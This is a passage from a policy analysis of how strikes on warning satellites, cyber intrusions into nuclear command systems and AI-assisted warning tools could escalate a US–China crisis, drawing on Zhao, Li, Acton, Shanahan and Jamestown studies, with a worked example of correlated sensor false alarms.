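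The risk of mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one would depend largely on the type of missile. Cruise missiles give off little heat and are hard for infrared satellites to see. The Jamestown Foundation article found that PLA writers discuss detecting them for air and missile defence, not as a trigger for nuclear launch. A conventional missile boosted by a large rocket would be easier to mistake. Zhao noted in his Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that the United States once planned to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched nuclear missiles but gave up the idea for this reason.

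China could break its no-first-use pledge even if it waited for impact before responding. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. A Chinese military text from 2004 also lists conventional attacks on nuclear infrastructure among the possible reasons for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence". Cheng points out that the text reaffirms no first use and may be meant to allow nuclear threats rather than nuclear strikes. If leaders did act on such an exception after impact, knowing that the warhead had been conventional, they would break a pledge that covers "any circumstances".

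Basing nuclear and conventional missiles separately would make this case rarer. Zhao and Li wrote in Acton and colleagues' volume that China was discovering that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces could help shield the conventional ones, and had become reluctant to separate them, although it had not mixed them for that purpose.

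## How faster warning and automated aids could escalate a US–China crisis

A conventional war could turn nuclear if one side damages the other's warning or command systems, even when no missile is heading for a nuclear base. Zhao and Li describe several ways this could happen in their 2017 chapter for Acton and colleagues, which draws on open Chinese publications and their interviews and roundtable. They found that Chinese strategists had traditionally paid little attention to inadvertent escalation, in which a war grows in ways neither side intended, and that many still doubted it could lead to nuclear use.

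### A strike on warning satellites

US infrared satellites warn of nuclear attack, but they also support regional missile defences, which mainly intercept conventional missiles. The earlier a defence battery learns of a launch, the larger the area it can protect. Zhao and Li describe how an attack on these satellites could escalate a war over Taiwan:

1. China destroys the satellites so that more of its conventional missiles get through to targets in the region. Some Chinese experts argued that China should consider doing this.
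2. The United States loses part of its ability to detect and intercept Chinese missiles aimed at the American homeland.
3. American officials fear that China is preparing to launch those missiles.
4. Washington strikes China's nuclear forces first.

The Chinese experts expected Washington to recognise that the operation was limited and conventional. They reasoned that China could not destroy the huge US nuclear force, so trying would make no military sense. Zhao and Li reply that a country can also use nuclear weapons to scare an opponent, and that American officials might take the loss of the satellites as preparation for that. Their reply is convincing because a strike meant to frighten needs only a few weapons, and many American officials doubt China's no-first-use pledge.

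China may be less likely to attack satellites than Americans think. Most of the experts interviewed, especially the technical specialists, doubted that anti-satellite weapons could bring a decisive advantage. But Washington would have to know about this reluctance for it to reduce the risk of escalation. Zhao and Li worry that US officials who expect an attack could misread ambiguous movements of anti-satellite weapons and destroy the weapons pre-emptively.

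In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Li and Zhao called this kind of mistake "misinterpreted warning" and described a related danger. Even if American officials did not expect a nuclear attack soon, they might fear losing the means to limit the damage from a later one. Finding and destroying mobile missiles requires working satellites and communications, so officials might feel they had to act before China disabled more of them. They might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or make nuclear threats. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already threatened nuclear use in response to attacks on such systems. This fear would be harder to calm than a misreading, because even if Beijing could convince Washington that it planned no nuclear strike, the satellites would still be disabled.

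### A false alarm with no second sensor

In 1995 Russian warning radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, which Russia thought might be a Trident missile from a US submarine. According to Zhao and Li, many analysts believe that Russia caught the mistake because it also had working satellites that helped clarify the situation.

If China crippled the American satellites, the United States would have to rely on radars on land and at sea. Zhao and Li think this would raise the chance of a false alarm that nobody could clear up. Chinese analysts did not seem to have considered this possibility.

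The 1995 case probably understates the danger, because that alarm came in peacetime. An American alarm in this scenario would come during a war, after China had attacked the satellites that could have shown it was false. US officers would at least know why they had no satellite data, and a cautious one would give less weight to a warning from radar alone. But satellites can also fail on their own. Zhao and Li point out that a country might blame such a failure on its opponent if it knew the opponent was developing anti-satellite weapons.

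Some Chinese strategists saw American confusion as a battlefield advantage. Nobody Zhao and Li interviewed raised the possibility that the United States, if it could no longer see clearly what China was doing, might mistake a Chinese exercise or the mobilization of missile forces for preparation to use nuclear weapons. One senior Chinese expert had written that anti-satellite weapons used by a country with a no-first-use policy "could not, by definition, provoke a nuclear attack", but that would be true only if Washington believed the pledge.

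### Intruders in the command system

Leaders use nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to receive warning and order the use of nuclear weapons. A government that trusts these systems can wait during a crisis, but it has a reason to act early if it thinks it may soon lose them.

Zhao and Li explain how a cyber intrusion could create that fear. To be able to attack Chinese NC3 in wartime, the United States would have to probe it in peacetime, and China might detect some of the probing. If technicians found an intrusion during a crisis, they could not quickly establish its extent or whether its purpose was spying or sabotage. Leaders might assume the worst and use nuclear weapons before losing control of them. They might also take the intrusion as a sign that strikes on their missiles were about to follow. An ordinary malfunction could lead them to the same conclusions.

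Defending against hackers can also raise the risk of an accidental launch, because a government that fears they could block a genuine launch order may adopt procedures that are harder to hack but less effective at preventing accidents.

Chinese analysts had reasons to worry. In 2014, the Obama administration reportedly stepped up efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch. In 2010, a technical fault had cut off a US base from fifty of its nuclear missiles, and experts at the PLA's National Defense University warned that hackers could cause a similar or worse failure.

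Even so, most of the experts interviewed did not think cyber threats to NC3 raised the risk of escalation by themselves. A threatened state could plan to fire early, but it could also build a backup system that did not use computer networks. They added that China's no-first-use policy ruled out a nuclear response to a cyber attack. Some noted that cyber attacks have rarely led to escalation. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of those attacks were presumably on less sensitive targets in peacetime. Zhao and Li saw clear advantages in a backup system, provided a country could bear the cost and protect it from other kinds of interference.

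Li returned to the subject with six American and Chinese co-authors. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, reported on four years of joint work and set out four kinds of dangerous situation:

- one country spies inside the core of the other's NC3;
- it spies on systems that NC3 shares or depends on, such as power supplies, perhaps without realising the connection;
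- it attacks those systems for purely conventional reasons;
- a malfunction or human error looks like a cyber attack, or triggers a false warning of incoming missiles, because the country already suspects its opponent and doubts its own defences.

They wrote that adding AI algorithms to NC3 makes the last of these more likely. They also warned that anxious states might adopt policies that make a crisis even less stable, such as launch on warning. This is probably the clearest criticism of launch on warning in any work with Li's name on it, though the work has six other authors.

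### Whether faster processing helps

Hypersonic and cyber weapons leave less time to respond to an attack. The Chinese experts in Zhao and Li's chapter agreed with Western analysts that faster warfare is inherently escalatory, but were slightly more optimistic about managing the risk because they thought new procedures and better information processing could keep up with the faster pace.

Judging by the US warning timeline, software that assessed the first satellite signals instantly would save only the two to three minutes that NORAD officers need, and it could not make the missile visible to ground radars any sooner. Fast processing also creates a new target. Zhao and Li warn that a cyber attack on NORAD's computers could prevent a warning from being authenticated in time, forcing the president into a hasty decision with incomplete information.

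Many Chinese experts also argued that military technology does not by itself make escalation more or less likely, and that how a country deploys and uses it matters more. A new warning satellite, for instance, need not make a government decide faster if it intends to wait for impact. But Zhao and Li knew of no in-depth Chinese research on how particular strategies would affect escalation.

### Remedies and who would accept them

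In 2018, Acton, Li and Zhao thought political relations were too poor for joint measures, so they focused on what each country could do alone. Governments could teach their leaders how easily an opponent might misread an attack, build command systems that survive damage, and plan operations that are harder to misinterpret. They also asked whether China and the United States could issue a joint statement recognising the risks of non-nuclear attacks on systems involved in nuclear command.

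Levite and colleagues explored more specific commitments. The two countries could promise not to hack into each other's core NC3. If one found an intruder anyway, it would notify the other, which would be expected to withdraw. Only leaders senior enough to authorise nuclear use could approve an attack on NC3. The countries might also agree to spare satellites used for early warning. They could reassure each other that they would not take steps towards much quicker launches, such as fitting warheads to missiles in peacetime or practising launch on warning. China's recent exercises and apparent loading of silos make that assurance harder to give.

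The Chinese participants generally welcomed the proposed ban on hacking core NC3. The Americans mostly found it inadvisable or impractical because they feared that it would weaken deterrence and that neither side could verify it. They preferred classified studies of the risks and tabletop exercises. The authors were exploring options, so Li's name on the report does not show that he supports all of them.

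One option the authors suggested was a satellite agreement that would ban spoofing, which feeds satellites false signals, but allow jamming. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would not help in the situation Zhao and Li described in 2017, because a jammed satellite, like a destroyed one, cannot help operators dismiss a false radar alarm.

### What the leaders have promised about AI

Li comments most directly on AI in nuclear forces in his 2025 Brookings essay, though only briefly. He reports that many Chinese scholars accept that AI makes militaries more efficient but worry that it makes accidental escalation more likely. He says they agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Li himself sees no major obstacle to a US–China consensus on this.

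Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden had already announced something very close to it in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The essay does not mention their statement. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, calls the statement an encouraging but nonbinding beginning in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

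Neither government seems to have withdrawn the statement since Donald Trump succeeded Biden. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" in a decision is weaker than requiring them to control it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

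All these promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. They barely cover automated decision aids, meaning software that sorts sensor data, assesses threats or suggests responses while a human keeps the decision. The earlier 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden's commitment did not cover the actions that inform the decision.

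### A human decision on a machine's warning

A leader with a few minutes to decide cannot check the sensors. Shanahan worries that AI will give leaders false confidence in what they are told. One model's error can spread to others, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much (automation bias). Leaders may not know that AI helped to produce the intelligence they receive. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

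The best-known example of a human overruling a warning system occurred in 1983, when a Soviet system that did not use AI reported an incoming American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, raises the possibility that an officer who trusted an AI system more would not have questioned it. The AI system might also deserve less trust than it received, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks and developers would have to train it on simulated ones.

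In a June 2025 survey for Jamestown of Chinese experts' writing, Alex Lewis Richter found some who thought AI could screen warning data quickly, separate real alarms from false ones and suggest responses. Others feared that the models would lack good training data, or that an enemy could deceive them by showing or hiding information.

Richter and Makena Tom judged in an April 2026 piece for the Jamestown Foundation that China has both satellites and radars but probably no dual-phenomenology rule requiring the two to agree. PLA-affiliated researchers have worked on fusion, in which software combines measurements from several sensors into a single result. Fusion can reduce noise and keep a system working if one sensor fails, but it can also make it harder to tell whether the satellites and radars each detected an attack or a strong signal from one outweighed a weak signal from the other.

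Richter and Tom say it is difficult to reach a confident conclusion, and their caution is justified because their evidence is mostly published research and China would have good reason to keep its actual launch rules secret. China could use fused verdicts only as advice, or run a separate algorithm for each type of sensor. Richter and Tom also think China is unlikely to have a system that retaliates automatically. A writer in the *PLA Daily* cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against such systems. The more realistic danger is that a human approves a launch because of a fused verdict that nobody has time to examine.

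A made-up example, which is not Li's, shows how much depends on keeping the sensors independent. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in a million checks:

*1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000*

Now suppose a tenth of the satellite's errors also mislead the radar, perhaps because the same software interprets both. They will then be wrong together about once in 10,000 checks:

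*1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000*

At one check a minute, the independent sensors would give a joint false alarm about every two years, compared with one every week for the sensors with shared errors. Real error rates are secret and presumably much lower, but the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the shared errors. If a tenth of the errors remained shared, AI would have to make each sensor a hundred times more accurate to bring joint false alarms back down to the independent sensors' rate.

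The same reasoning applies to the officer on duty. Petrov was useful because he did not repeat the computer's mistake. An officer who sees only the software's combined assessment and a high confidence score will usually be wrong when the software is wrong, and so adds little protection.

AI could still make warning safer if it removed enough false alarms to outweigh the harm from some shared errors. The *Texas National Security Review* article also argues that militaries have strong reasons to be careful, since they want systems that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation. Officers may trust a good system too little and so lose some of its benefit. The article links the danger to a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike, because a confident country has less reason to take risks with AI. China is in a weaker position than the United States by that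 standard. Li and Wu's work on US damage limitation explains why China's confidence might be low, though a larger and more mobile force could raise it.

The risk of escalation would also depend heavily on how China used any minutes it saved. If software assessed the satellite data faster, leaders could use the extra time to wait for the radars, in which case AI would support dual phenomenology, or they could launch sooner. The software would be the same in both cases, which supports the Chinese experts' view that strategy matters more than technology.
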